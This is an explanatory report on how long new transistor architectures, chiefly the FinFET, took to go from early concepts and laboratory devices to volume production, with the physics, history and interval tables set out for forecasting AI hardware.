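# How long new transistor architectures take to reach leading-edge chips: the FinFET record and its use in forecasting AI hardware

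## What is a transistor architecture, and when is one "invented" or "adopted"?

A transistor is an electrical switch, and the processors in computers, phones and AI data centres contain billions of them. Its architecture is the shape of the channel that carries the current and the position of the gate that turns the current on and off. For about fifty years chipmakers built flat, or planar, transistors. In 2011 Intel moved its most advanced chips to FinFETs, whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin. In the 2020s the leading manufacturers began moving to gate-all-around transistors, whose gate surrounds the channel completely. A fourth architecture, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), stacks one transistor on top of another. It works in laboratories but has not reached volume production (manufacture in large numbers for sale).

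Anyone forecasting how fast AI hardware will improve must assume how long the next change in transistor architecture will take, and the obvious evidence is how long earlier changes took. But the length of a change depends on which events mark its start and end, and people who write about chips choose very different ones. This section starts with the physics, which explains why manufacturers change the transistor's shape.

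### How the switch works

Nearly every logic chip uses one kind of transistor, the metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor (MOSFET). Electrons enter its channel from a region called the source and leave through another called the drain. A very thin insulator, the gate oxide, separates the channel from an electrode called the gate. Almost no current passes through the gate, which acts on the channel only through its electric field.

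The gate's electric field raises or lowers an energy barrier, as Lundstrom (2023) explains in *Transistors!*. With no voltage on the gate, the barrier between the source and the channel is so high that very few electrons have enough heat energy to cross it. A positive gate voltage lowers the barrier, and electrons cross it and flow to the drain. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which a significant current begins to flow, about 0.3 volts in one set of Intel FinFETs that Lundstrom uses as an exercise. This threshold is partly a convention, because the current does not start suddenly there. Below it, the current shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero.

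This leftover current wastes a lot of power in a chip with billions of transistors. Standby power equals the number of idle transistors times the supply voltage times the leakage current of each. In the densest digital systems, according to Lundstrom, it takes roughly half the power budget, leaving only half for useful switching.

Logic circuits also need two types of transistor. A positive gate voltage, measured relative to the source, turns on the n-type, and a negative one turns on the p-type. Designers wire them in pairs so that one is off whenever the other is on, and the pair draws little power except when it switches. This arrangement is called complementary MOS, or CMOS, and the C in CFET also stands for "complementary".

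### Why a short channel is hard to turn off

In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), Chenming Hu, the Berkeley engineer who co-invented the FinFET, compared the problem to stopping the water in a garden hose on a soggy lawn. Many hands can press on a long hose, but a very short one has room for only one finger, and the ground gives way underneath.

The drain also carries a positive voltage, which lowers the barrier wherever its field reaches. In a long transistor, the drain is too far from the source to affect the barrier, so the gate alone sets the barrier's height. As the channel gets shorter, the drain's field reaches the source end and lowers the barrier even when the gate is off. Engineers call this drain-induced barrier lowering, and it is the best known of the "short-channel effects". The deterioration can be abrupt. Lundstrom shows measurements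 of two transistors from the same manufacturing technology. The one with a channel 105 nanometres (nm) long works well, but the one with an 85 nm channel leaks so much that it is unusable.

The standard measure of how well a transistor turns off is the subthreshold swing, S. It is the change in gate voltage, below threshold, that changes the current tenfold:

S = (kT/q) × ln 10 × (1 + Cd/Cox)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron, so kT/q is a voltage, about 26 millivolts (mV) at room temperature. The formula includes it because the share of electrons with enough heat energy to cross a barrier falls exponentially with the barrier's height. The natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, converts that exponential into factors of ten. Multiplied together, the first two terms give 60 mV per tenfold change ("per decade"), which is the minimum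 for any MOSFET at room temperature, whatever its shape.

The term in brackets accounts for gate voltage that never reaches the channel. Cox is the capacitance of the gate oxide, and Cd is the capacitance of the depletion layer, the silicon under the channel that the gate voltage has cleared of mobile charge. The two act as capacitors in series, so the gate voltage divides between them. If Cd is small compared with Cox, nearly all of the voltage goes into moving the barrier. For a planar transistor with an oxide 1.2 nm thick, Lundstrom calculates a Cd/Cox of about 0.1, which gives a swing of 66 mV per decade. The formula leaves out the drain, which partly controls the barrier in a short transistor and makes the real swing worse than the formula gives.

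A difference of a few tens of millivolts per decade in S has a large effect on leakage. *Lecture 5*, a set of university course slides by Banerjee, gives a typical range of 60 to 100 mV per decade. If the threshold is 0.3 volts, switching the gate fully off cuts the current by a factor of 100,000 at 60 mV per decade but only 1,000 at 100, so the second transistor leaks a hundred times as much as the first.

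The swing also limits how far the supply voltage can fall. A lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold to keep the same speed, and leakage rises tenfold each time the threshold drops by one S. Hu told IEEE Spectrum that the supply voltage fell from 2.5 volts for 250 nm transistors to 1.8 at 180 nm and 1.3 at 130 nm. Continuing that pattern would have given 0.9 volts at 90 nm and 0.45 at 45 nm, but the industry used 1.2 and 0.9. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so twice the expected voltage means four times the power.

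For decades, engineers limited the drain's influence on the channel while keeping the transistor planar. Lundstrom writes that they thinned the gate oxide from 120 nm to just over 1 nm, which brought the gate closer to the channel. They also added more dopant atoms (deliberate impurities) to the silicon, which makes it harder for the drain's field to penetrate. Both methods eventually reached their limits. Electrons tunnel through an oxide much thinner than 1 nm, and other insulating materials reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Heavier doping narrows the depletion layer, which raises Cd and therefore, by the formula, the swing.

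### Four shapes

In a planar transistor, the channel lies at the surface of the silicon and the gate sits on top of it. Hu compares the silicon below the channel, which the gate controls poorly, to a soggy lawn.

The FinFET turns the channel into an upright fin and wraps the gate around two or three of its sides. Because the fin is thin, the gate can control all of the silicon in it, a condition called "fully depleted", and the Cd term almost vanishes. Bohr and Mistry (2011), in *Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology*, reported that Intel's three-sided version, Tri-Gate, switched 37% faster at low voltage than the company's previous planar transistor, or used less than half the power at the same speed, and added only 2–3% to the cost of processing. These are a manufacturer's figures from a product launch, and they compare a 22 nm FinFET with a 32 nm planar transistor, so some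 of the gain comes from ordinary shrinking. The FinFET is also not a perfect switch. Lundstrom reads a swing of about 75 mV per decade from the published curves of a later Intel version.

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate also covers the one side of the channel that a FinFET leaves open. In production designs, the channel is a stack of flat silicon ribbons, called nanosheets, with insulator and gate metal wrapped around each one. The reason for the change is much the same as before. A shorter gate needs a thinner fin, and IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020), an engineering society's long-range forecast for chip technology, named the limit on fin width as a main reason why FinFETs would have to be replaced. Designers can also make nanosheets wider or narrower to suit a circuit, whereas they can increase a FinFET's current only by adding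 whole fins.

The CFET has a different purpose, which is to save area by stacking the n-type and p-type transistors of a CMOS pair. In the other three architectures, they sit side by side. Stacking "essentially doubles the transistor density", according to Soft Machines' blog essay *Moore's Law, past and future*, but gives the gate no further control over the channel.

Density matters more at this stage because channels cannot get much shorter. Lundstrom reproduces simulations of a gate-all-around nanowire with nearly ideal gate control, which still switches well with a 10 nm channel. At 7 nm, a substantial part of the off-state current tunnels through the barrier instead of climbing over it, and at 4 nm most of it does. Changing the gate's shape does not solve this problem. IEEE therefore projected that channel length would level off at around 12 nm and gate pitch, the distance from one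 gate to the next, at 38 nm. Tom's Hardware reports that the Belgian research centre imec expects gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030, with CFETs among the ways to pack transistors more tightly after that.

The first two changes of architecture fixed a problem with transistors failing to turn off, while the third would mainly save space. This difference is a reason for some caution in using the first two to predict the third.

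### What "5 nm" measures

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and the leading edge is the most advanced node in volume production for logic chips at a given time. Node names such as "22 nm" or "5 nm" no longer correspond to measurements. The name used to be half the metal pitch (the distance from one wire to the next in the tightest layer of wiring), which was close to the gate length. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, recounts how marketing pressure in the 1990s loosened the definition, until each new name was simply 70% of the last one.

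Manufacturers called the technology in the most advanced logic chips of 2020 "5 nm". Its tightest metal pitch was 36 nm, so under the old rule it would have been the 18 nm node.

Engineers who want a physical measure use the pitches themselves. IEEE labels each generation by its gate pitch, its metal pitch and the number of transistor tiers. Soft Machines multiplies the two pitches to get the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Node names are a poor measure of adoption because they do not identify the architecture. Samsung's 3 nm node uses gate-all-around transistors, while TSMC's uses FinFETs. A forecast that "2 nm" or "1 nm" chips will arrive in a certain year therefore does not predict which transistor architecture they will use.

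### Where the clock starts and stops

The earliest possible start date is the first concept, meaning the first patent, paper or proposal that describes the device. Counting from this date gives the longest and least informative intervals, because a device can be described before anyone can build it. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on the field-effect transistor in 1925, but nobody made a working MOSFET until about 1960.

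A first working device is firmer evidence, and it usually has a publication date. But it may be far too large to compete with what factories already make, or it may have been built with methods that no factory could adopt. A third possible start date is therefore when someone first builds a device that has a short enough channel to be useful and could plausibly be manufactured. Hu claimed both for the Berkeley FinFET of 1999, telling IEEE Spectrum that his group had found a way to make the transistor manufacturable and had shown how it could reach channel lengths of 25 nm and then 10 nm. When people in the industry asked him in 2000 how long production would take, he said about ten years, and he later judged that he had been off by one year. The time to production is twice as long if counted from the fin-shaped transistor that Hitachi engineers built in 1989.

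The third date is the most useful for forecasting, because the work that remains after it is mostly engineering. It is also the most open to dispute, because "manufacturable" is a judgement, often the inventor's own, and is easier to make with hindsight. The CFET is a current example. I-Connect007 carried Intel's 2023 announcement of stacked transistors at a gate pitch of 60 nm, and Semiconductor Digest described a working CFET inverter, the simplest logic gate, that TSMC built at 48 nm. Both devices are small enough to be interesting, but outsiders can hardly tell yet whether either counts as manufacturable.

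The end date can also be defined in several ways. One option is the first test chip, usually a block of memory, which proves that billions of the new transistors can work together. Another is the start of volume production, which companies like to announce, though they seldom state how many wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) they count as volume. A third is the date a product goes on sale, which is easier to verify because anyone can buy one and cut it open. For Intel's 22 nm node, the first and last of these dates were about two and a half years apart. Bohr and Mistry date the memory test chip to September 2009 and planned production to the second half of 2011, and the processors went on sale in April 2012.

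Adoption by a second manufacturer is a stricter test, because it shows that the architecture does not depend on one company's factories or its willingness to absorb the cost. The most relevant event for AI comes later still, when the new transistor is first used in an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for neural network arithmetic. Accelerators are not always the first products on a node. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 on TSMC's 5 nm technology, which was already in shipping products in 2020.

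The years on imec's latest roadmap are another kind of date. Wccftech points out that they mark the end of development, not the start of production, so a reader who treats them as production dates will expect the technology too early.

### Base rates, reference classes and censored cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of cases the forecaster accepts as comparable.

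Suppose a couple want to know how long their house will take to sell. Their reference class is the five houses on their street that went up for sale in the past year. Four sold, after 3, 4, 6 and 7 weeks, and the fifth is still unsold after 30 weeks. The fifth is a censored case, because we know only that it will take at least 30 weeks to sell. Leaving it out gives a base rate of 5 weeks, the average of the four sales, which is biased towards quick sales. Counting it as 30 weeks, the least it can be, raises the average to 10. The median, the middle value of the five, is 6 weeks however long the last house takes, so analysts of such data often prefer medians.

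Leading-edge chips have completed two changes of transistor architecture, from planar to FinFET and from FinFET to gate-all-around. The CFET is a third, censored case because it has not yet been adopted. A forecaster can add other deep changes to the transistor, such as new gate insulators, but those cases resemble the CFET less. Some designs never become the standard at the leading edge. Hu's 1996 proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA contained two designs, the FinFET and a transistor made in an ultrathin film of silicon on an insulator. In 2011 he still expected both to find a place in the industry, but only the FinFET became the leading-edge standard. A base rate that counts only adopted architectures can show how long adoption took, but not how likely a promising design is to be adopted.

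## How long did the change from planar transistors to FinFETs take?

Intel began volume production of FinFETs in 2011, 22 years after engineers at Hitachi built a fin-shaped transistor and about twelve years after a team at the University of California, Berkeley, made both n-type and p-type FinFETs with shorter gates than Intel's. The change took 44 years if measured from the first analysis of a transistor with two gates, or two years from Intel's own test chip. Other manufacturers began volume production three or four years after Intel.

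### Two gates, then a fin

A gate on one side of a transistor's channel controls the far side poorly, and a second gate opposite the first corrects this. The FinFET relies on this principle, which is older than the fin shape. H. R. Farrah of the Bendix Corporation and R. F. Steinberg published an analysis of a double-gate transistor in 1967. It was a thin-film transistor, whose channel is a deposited layer rather than part of a silicon wafer, so it is only a distant ancestor of the transistors in a processor.

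Toshihiro Sekigawa, at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory, applied the idea to the MOSFET. He described a double-gate version in a 1980 patent, and in 1984 he and Yutaka Hayashi published a paper on it, calling the device XMOS. The laboratory's successor, AIST (2004), dates the original proposal to 1984. It is safer to treat 1984 as the date of a calculation, because the paper's title begins "Calculated threshold-voltage characteristics", although some accounts say the two men also built the device that year.

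The XMOS was still flat, with one gate above the channel and the other beneath it. A buried gate is awkward to make because it has to line up with the gate above. A fin avoids this problem because its channel stands upright, exposing both faces so that one strip of gate material laid across the fin can cover them.

Digh Hisamoto and three colleagues at Hitachi presented a transistor of this kind, called DELTA, in December 1989. In the journal version, *A fully depleted lean-channel transistor (DELTA)*, Hisamoto, Kaga and colleagues (1990) reported using selective oxidation to insulate the fin from the wafer, while keeping the silicon's crystal quality as good as in an ordinary device. Their experiments and three-dimensional simulations showed that the gate controlled the channel effectively. According to IEEE's (2019) award citation for Hisamoto, he used a conventional silicon process.

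Hisamoto told the historians O'Reagan and Fleming that DELTA, too, built on earlier work, a "trench transistor" that Texas Instruments had studied in the mid-1980s (*The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005*, 2018). Other researchers were also approaching the same shape. In 1996, Effendi Leobandung and Stephen Chou at the University of Minnesota described a transistor divided into many narrow channels, each 35 nm wide and 70 nm long.

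### The Berkeley devices

The US defence research agency DARPA then asked for transistors smaller than 25 nm, when the industry was using 250 nm ones. Sources disagree about when this happened. IEEE (2020), in a profile of Chenming Hu, dates the start of the effort to mid-1995. Hu told IEEE Spectrum that the request for proposals came in 1996, while O'Reagan and Fleming put it in 1997. The date of Berkeley's contract is more certain, because Hu remembered it as 1997 and the team's 1999 paper acknowledges a DARPA contract with "97" in its number.

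Fabian Pease, who ran the programme, wanted to know whether an exotic new device would have to replace the MOSFET. According to O'Reagan and Fleming, he received ten to twelve proposals from IBM, AT&T, Stanford and others, all for smaller MOSFETs. Pease remembered Berkeley's as the most thorough.

Hisamoto joined the Berkeley team on leave from Hitachi shortly after it submitted the proposal. He was the first author of its 1998 paper, *A folded-channel MOSFET for deep-sub-tenth micron era* (Hisamoto, Lee and colleagues, 1998), which reported n-type transistors with gates as short as 20 nm. Each transistor's two gates lined up automatically with each other and with the source and drain, and the fins were low enough to leave the surface nearly flat, which simplified manufacture. The team added the gate and its insulator after the source and drain, so new insulating materials would not have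 to survive the heat of the earlier steps. The 17 nm gate length that some chronologies give for the 1998 device comes from a later journal paper, *FinFET* (Hisamoto, Lee and colleagues, 2000).

The p-type followed in December 1999. Huang, Lee and colleagues (1999), in *Sub 50-nm FinFET*, described how they made it:

1. They thinned a film of silicon on an insulator from 100 nm to 50 nm, then used an electron beam to pattern narrow fins in it. The finished fins were 15 to 30 nm thick.
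2. They covered each fin with silicon-germanium and etched a gap across it, which left the source on one side and the drain on the other.
3. They lined the walls of the gap with silicon nitride until less than 20 nm of open space remained. This space set the length of the gate.
4. They grew 2.5 nm of oxide on the sides of the fin and deposited the gate over it.

The shortest of these transistors had an 18 nm gate. The team found that the subthreshold swing got worse once the fin was thicker than about 70% of the gate length. A device with five fins carried five times the current of a device with one. Simulations that closely matched the measured devices also predicted good behaviour with a 10 nm gate and a 7 nm fin.

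These were still laboratory devices. They had no metal wiring, and the team measured them by touching probes to the source and drain. But their gates were already shorter than those of the transistors that reached the market twelve years later. WikiChip's *22 nm lithography process* gives a gate length of 26 nm and a fin width of 8 nm for the transistors Intel put into production in 2011. Berkeley's fins were two to four times as thick.

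### From Berkeley to Intel's factories

The industry noticed the FinFET at once. Intel invited Hu to speak three times in 2000, the year of his ten-year forecast. *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011) reports that Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, AMD, Motorola and UMC helped to fund more FinFET research at Berkeley. A separate team measured a swing of about 67 mV per decade, only 13% above the theoretical minimum, in *A sub 40-nm body thickness n-type FinFET* (Fried, Johnson and colleagues, 2001).

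In November 2001, however, Intel announced a different design, the "depleted substrate transistor", which is built in an ultra-thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator. Intel expected to begin using elements of it in products as early as 2005 (Intel, 2001). The design resembles the other one in Hu's DARPA proposal. Ten years later, Bohr and Mistry marked transistors of this general kind "Not used by Intel" and estimated that the special wafers would add about 10% to the cost of processing.

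Intel's own Tri-Gate research is usually dated to 2002, but Mark Bohr, quoted by Rhodes in 2011, said only that the work took place "in the 2000s".

In 2004 Samsung demonstrated memory chips with FinFETs on ordinary "bulk" silicon wafers. The Berkeley devices had needed more expensive wafers with a buried layer of insulator. Intel also chose bulk wafers, and SEMI honoured an Intel team for getting bulk FinFETs into production (*Awards presented to Chenming Hu, Alex Lidow, and Intel staff*, 2016). Toshiba, IBM and AMD announced a very small FinFET memory cell in December 2008, but none of the three was first to volume production.

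Intel's test chip followed in September 2009. It held 364 megabits of memory and more than 2.9 billion transistors, and Bohr and Mistry say its transistors and wiring had the same features as those in Intel's 22 nm processors. Intel still had to make whole processors in quantity. It announced the new transistor on 4 May 2011 and planned to start volume production in the second half of the year. WikiChip and IEEE's profile of Hu confirm 2011 as the year of first production. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started* gives 2012 for commercial use. This agrees with Intel's sale of its first FinFET processors, code-named Ivy Bridge, from April of that year.

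### The manufacturers that followed

*Intel Announces first 22nm 3D Tri-Gate Transistors, Shipping in 2H 2011* (Shimpi, 2011) reported that Intel did not expect its competitors to adopt a similar transistor until the 14 nm node. This was roughly right. O'Reagan and Fleming cite a 2011 newspaper report in which several competitors called Intel's decision a potentially disastrous gamble. IBM's 22 nm technology, which WikiChip dates to 2013, still used planar transistors.

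TSMC and Samsung, which make chips for other companies, switched to FinFETs at their 16 nm and 14 nm nodes in 2014 and 2015. These dates are less certain than Intel's. Some chronologies have TSMC starting 16 nm production in 2013, which may refer to trial runs, while WikiChip dates the 16 nm generation to late 2015. A lag of three to four years behind Intel is a fair estimate. Most chip designers own no factories, so they had to wait for these manufacturers to adopt FinFETs while Intel was already selling its own FinFET processors.

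### Who invented the FinFET?

Berkeley used the name "FinFET" in a press release of 22 November 1999, which Tillotson (1999) copied to a mailing list as *New smaller transistor geometry developed*. The name also appears in the title of the December 1999 conference paper, a year before the journal paper in which a common account says the Berkeley team coined it. A commenter in Slashdot's *18 nanometer transistor* discussion soon complained that the name was a new buzzword.

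Credit for the device is harder to assign, and IEEE has given major awards to two people. Its 2019 citation for Hisamoto says that today's FinFETs use most of the operating concepts he introduced. In 2020 it gave Hu its Medal of Honor, and its profile of him (IEEE, 2020) describes the earlier FinFET-like ideas as theoretical. In the profile, Hu says that even the people who wrote those papers "did not pursue it". But Hisamoto did pursue it. Hitachi built and tested DELTA, and Hisamoto then went to Berkeley, where he was first author of the 1998 paper and a co-author of the 1999 one.

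Where Hu himself got the idea is less clear. Several members of the Berkeley team told O'Reagan and Fleming that the basic idea was Hisamoto's, but Hu remembered sketching the fin on a long flight, without drawing on Japanese research. The papers are inconclusive. Although Hisamoto co-wrote the 1999 paper, it cites the team's own 1998 paper for the FinFET and does not cite DELTA. Fried and colleagues, who had no part in either project, credited Hisamoto's 1989 results.

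Patents do not help much either. Hu said in the November 1999 press release that the team had decided not to patent the FinFET because it wanted the widest possible use. The inventors nevertheless filed for a patent in October 2000, and O'Reagan and Fleming count 1,026 later patents that cite it. Intel did not claim in 2011 to have invented the FinFET. Bohr and Mistry's slides label two earlier Intel transistor technologies "Invented" but label Tri-Gate "First to Implement."

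According to the published record, Hisamoto's group at Hitachi built the fin-shaped transistor, and the Berkeley team, which included Hisamoto, developed the short-gate version that persuaded the industry. In *The Historical Development Of Non-Planar Devices*, Hisamoto (2024) describes the FinFET as combining research on double gates with research on non-planar shapes.

### Which interval to use

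The table gives the interval from each starting event, in calendar years.

| Starting event | Year | Years to Intel's volume production (2011) | Years to production at TSMC and Samsung (2014–2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-gate analysis | 1967 | 44 | 47–48 |
| Sekigawa's patent | 1980 | 31 | 34–35 |
| XMOS paper | 1984 | 27 | 30–31 |
| DELTA | 1989 | 22 | 25–26 |
| Berkeley's DARPA contract | 1997 | 14 | 17–18 |
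| Berkeley n-type device | 1998 | 13 | 16–17 |
| Berkeley p-type device | 1999 | 12 | 15–16 |
| Intel test chip | 2009 | 2 | 5–6 |

Anyone who prefers the date when customers could buy a processor should add a year to the third column.

The intervals from 1967, 1980 and 1984 are of little use for forecasting because they start from concepts that nobody at the time could have picked out from the proposals that led nowhere. The 22 years from DELTA are more useful as a rough guide to how long a new transistor shape will take to reach leading-edge chips when a laboratory has built a working transistor but has not yet shown it at the size the industry will eventually need.

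The 12 or 13 years from Berkeley apply to a more mature device, with n-type and p-type versions that both work at a competitive size and a manufacturing process similar to existing ones. Even this start date relies on hindsight. Intel was promoting a different transistor in 2001, and Hu told IEEE Spectrum that from 2002 the industry's roadmap listed both of his designs as likely successors to the planar transistor. A forecaster in 2000 could reasonably have said "about ten years, if the industry chooses this one", but the interval doesn't help predict whether the industry will choose a design.

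The two years from the test chip apply once a manufacturer has billions of the new transistors working together and has chosen a node for them. Outsiders may learn of that choice late. Intel announced that its 22 nm node would use Tri-Gate transistors only months before production was due to begin.

For AI hardware, the last column is often the relevant one, because many designers of AI chips depend on outside manufacturers. The extra three to four years may not apply in full to a future change, depending on which company makes the new transistor first. If TSMC is first, its customers can use the transistor without waiting for a second company to catch up.

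## Why did FinFETs wait more than a decade after a working demonstration?

Planar transistors kept getting better for most of the twelve years between Berkeley's p-type FinFET and Intel's first production, so no manufacturer had to take the risk of replacing them. Intel also needed about seven years to research fins and three to develop them, and it delayed the change roughly two more years by keeping its 32 nm transistors planar. Manufacturers that make chips for other companies had another problem, because their customers' design tools were built for planar transistors.

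### How planar transistors kept improving

In IEEE's profile of him, Hu explained the wait by saying "It was not broken yet," referring to the industry's ability to make circuits more compact. That ability lasted, but the power savings that used to come with it ended around 2003.

Robert Dennard explained those savings in 1974, and Intel's Kuhn (2009) summarised his rules in *Moore's Law past 32nm*. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and supply voltage by the same factor, its current shrinks by that factor too. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by the square of the factor, as the transistor's area does. A square millimetre of chip then holds more transistors but uses no more power. Kuhn wrote that this scaling ended, unnoticed, at the 130 nm node.

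The voltages Hu gave IEEE Spectrum show the penalty growing. The table's last column is the square of the ratio of actual voltage to trend voltage.

| Node | Voltage on trend | Actual voltage | Switching power compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 2.5 V | 2.5 V | 1 |
| 180 nm | 1.8 V | 1.8 V | 1 |
| 130 nm | 1.3 V | 1.3 V | 1 |
| 90 nm | 0.9 V | 1.2 V | 1.8 |
| 45 nm | 0.45 V | 0.9 V | 4 |

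The true excess power at 45 nm may have been larger. *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors* reported the speed of Intel's test circuits at 1.1 volts. At that voltage, power would be six times the trend value.

Two changes of material kept planar transistors competitive despite this. Intel introduced the first, strained silicon, at 90 nm in 2003. Stretching the channel along its length helps electrons move through it, while squeezing it helps holes, the positive charge carriers in p-type transistors, as Yin and Yao explain in *Advanced Transistor Process Technology from 22- to 14-nm Node*. To squeeze a channel, manufacturers etch away the silicon at both ends and grow silicon-germanium in its place. Its atoms sit further apart than silicon's, so it pushes inwards on the channel. In n-type transistors, a film deposited over the top stretches the channel instead. A strained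 transistor carries more current at the same size and voltage, and Intel could increase the strain by adding more germanium. According to Mistry and colleagues, the germanium share rose from 17% at 90 nm to 23% at 65 nm and 30% at 45 nm.

The second change, high-k metal gates, reached production at 45 nm in 2007 and dealt with current leaking through the gate oxide. By 2003 the oxide was 1.2 nm thick, or about five atoms, and Intel did not thin it at the next node because too many electrons were already tunnelling through. Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), in *The High-k Solution*, describe the way out. An insulator's effect on the channel depends on its thickness and on its dielectric constant, k, which measures how well it concentrates an electric field. A material with a higher k can be thicker and still have the same effect:

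equivalent oxide thickness = actual thickness × (k of silicon dioxide / k of the new material)

Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4, and Yin and Yao list hafnium oxide at 26 to 30. A 3 nm film of hafnium oxide therefore acts on the channel like less than half a nanometre of silicon dioxide, but far fewer electrons tunnel through it.

The first transistors with the new insulator were slow and hard to turn on because the insulator worked badly with a silicon gate. Vibrations in the insulator scattered the electrons in the channel. A metal gate contains hundreds of times as many electrons as a silicon one, and they screen out the vibrations. But few suitable metals could survive the heat used to finish the source and drain. Intel solved this by building each transistor with a temporary silicon gate, heating the wafer, and then replacing the gate with metal. This "gate-last" method cut gate leakage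 more than 25-fold in n-type transistors and 1,000-fold in p-type ones, compared with Intel's 65 nm technology.

Neither change stopped the drain from influencing a short channel. Leakage between source and drain had roughly tripled with each generation for many years. In October 2007, Bohr and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether the new planar transistor would scale to 22 nm. Strain was also becoming less effective because tighter spacing left less room for the materials that produce it.

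At 22 nm, the FinFET had to beat the best planar transistor Intel could build for that node, which was a harder test than beating the one already on sale. Planar transistors would still have worked, and Intel kept them as a low-risk fallback but expected much smaller gains from them, according to Real World Tech's *Intel's 22nm Tri-Gate Transistors*. Bohr's slides, *Silicon Technology Leadership for the Mobility Era*, give planar transistors a subthreshold swing of about 100 mV per decade and Tri-Gate less than 80. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, the Tri-Gate would leak less than a fifth as much. Semiconductor Digest reported that Bohr said in 2011 that Intel chose Tri-Gate in 2008, when the gain over a 22 nm planar transistor looked large enough to justify the effort and cost.

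### Turning a fin into a factory process

The lithography machines of the time could not directly print a fin as narrow as 8 nm. Engineers get around this by coating the sides of a temporary block with a thin film, removing the block, and using the remaining film as a mask for etching the fins, so the thickness of the film sets the width of the fin. Intel says it invented this kind of patterning in 1997, and Mayberry (2011), in *Enabling Breakthroughs In Technology*, concluded that lithography had not limited the company's early exploration of small transistors.

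Making billions of fins alike was harder than demonstrating a working transistor. If a fin is too wide, the gate loses control of the silicon in the middle. A fin's height affects how much current it carries, because current flows along both sides as well as the top. Intel's fins were 34 nm high and 8 nm wide, so each had an effective width of 34 + 34 + 8 = 76 nm. An error of 1 nm in height changes that width by 2 nm, or 2.6%.

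The switch to bulk wafers made fin height harder to control. On a wafer with a buried insulator, the thickness of the silicon film sets the height of the fin. On a bulk wafer, manufacturers fill the trenches between the fins with oxide and then etch part of it away, so the height depends on how evenly they etch. Slides from NCCAVS, a Californian vacuum-technology group, list bulk wafers as cheaper but with possibly greater variation in fin height.

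Fins did remove another source of variation. In a very small planar transistor, a difference of a few dopant atoms in the channel noticeably changes the threshold voltage. Bhattacharya and Jha (2014), in *FinFETs*, cite a case in which three standard deviations of this variation exceed the average threshold voltage. A fin needs almost no dopant because its shape limits the reach of the drain's field.

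Small FinFET circuits worked early, with the first inverter chain and memory cell in 2002 and a 20-megabit memory array in 2004 (NCCAVS, 2014). From there, Intel brought the FinFET to the factory in four stages, which Bohr and Mistry call research, pathfinding, development and manufacturing.

Mayberry, who ran Intel's components research, divides the work into three phases. In the late 1990s his group explored ways to make very small transistors. In the early 2000s it built planar, thin-film, FinFET and Tri-Gate transistors and compared them, because no one had systematically studied how non-planar devices would scale, despite fifteen years of discussion. In the mid-2000s it moved the Tri-Gate to bulk silicon to save money and made n-type and p-type versions work together. It also added strain, high-k insulators and metal gates, because these improvements had prolonged the planar transistor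 and the Tri-Gate had to match them. His slides describe this last task as catching up to planar.

In June 2006, Intel announced that it had combined all these elements (Intel, 2006). Its Tri-Gate transistor carried 45% more current than the 65 nm planar transistors then on sale, or leaked 50 times less when off. But Intel's 45 nm planar transistor, introduced the following year, carried 25% more current than the 65 nm one at equal leakage. If the test conditions were comparable, about half of the advertised increase in current was available without fins.

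In June 2006 Intel was still in pathfinding, the stage in which a manufacturer picks a technology for a particular node, and had not decided whether to use Tri-Gate at 32 nm, at 22 nm or at all. In *Intel touts CMOS tri-gate integration* (Vogler and Montgomery, 2006), Mayberry said that Intel had built only small arrays and was far from a test chip with a billion transistors. He thought development would take a couple of years after a decision, which meant production in 2010, give or take a year. Tom's Hardware's *Intel considers 3D transistors for 32 nm processors* reported him as saying that mass production was possible at 32 nm, then due at the end of 2009. Intel kept planar transistors at 32 nm. According to Chipworks (2011), a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, Intel committed to Tri-Gate for 22 nm in 2008, after its researchers had shown that the gate-last method worked on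 fins.

Development then took three years. At this stage, Intel's engineers adjust the manufacturing process and the first products to suit each other and reduce defects until enough chips on each wafer work. For manufacturing, Intel copies the finished process as exactly as it can into its other factories. It planned to use five factories for the 22 nm node.

TSMC took about as long. TechInsights reports that the company began full-scale FinFET development in 2011, after three years of pathfinding, and volume production followed three or four years later.

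### Designing circuits in whole fins

A circuit designer can make a planar transistor almost any width, and so give it almost any current. A FinFET must have a whole number of fins, so with Intel's dimensions the available widths are 76 nm, 152 nm, 228 nm and so on. A designer who wants 110 nm has to accept too little current or too much. Shorter fins would give finer steps but take up more area, while very tall ones can be mechanically unstable.

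The restriction to whole fins matters most in small circuits. The six transistors in a standard memory cell need strengths in the right proportion, and when most of them have a single fin, designers have little room to adjust them. Kuhn (2012), in *Considerations for Ultimate CMOS Scaling*, wrote that the restriction causes the most trouble in memory and low-power circuits.

Designers usually assemble chips from libraries of ready-made logic cells and larger blocks licensed from other companies, and they use software to predict how the finished layout will behave. FinFETs required changes to the cells, the blocks and the software. Hu told IEEE Spectrum that the interaction between transistor and circuit design was probably a bigger limitation than manufacturing variation, and that Intel had an advantage because its designers and process engineers worked for the same company.

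TSMC had to prepare hundreds of other companies for FinFETs. In 2011 Maria Marced, president of its European arm, said its 20 nm node would stay planar because the "ecosystem" of design tools, licensed blocks and design kits had to be ready first, according to Softpedia's *Intel's Tri-Gate Transistors Won't be Used by TSMC Yet*. The company supplied version 1.0 of its FinFET design kits in 2013, according to TSMC's *Technology Leadership* (2013). That September it released tested design procedures, which covered placing cells in fin-sized steps (TSMC, 2013).

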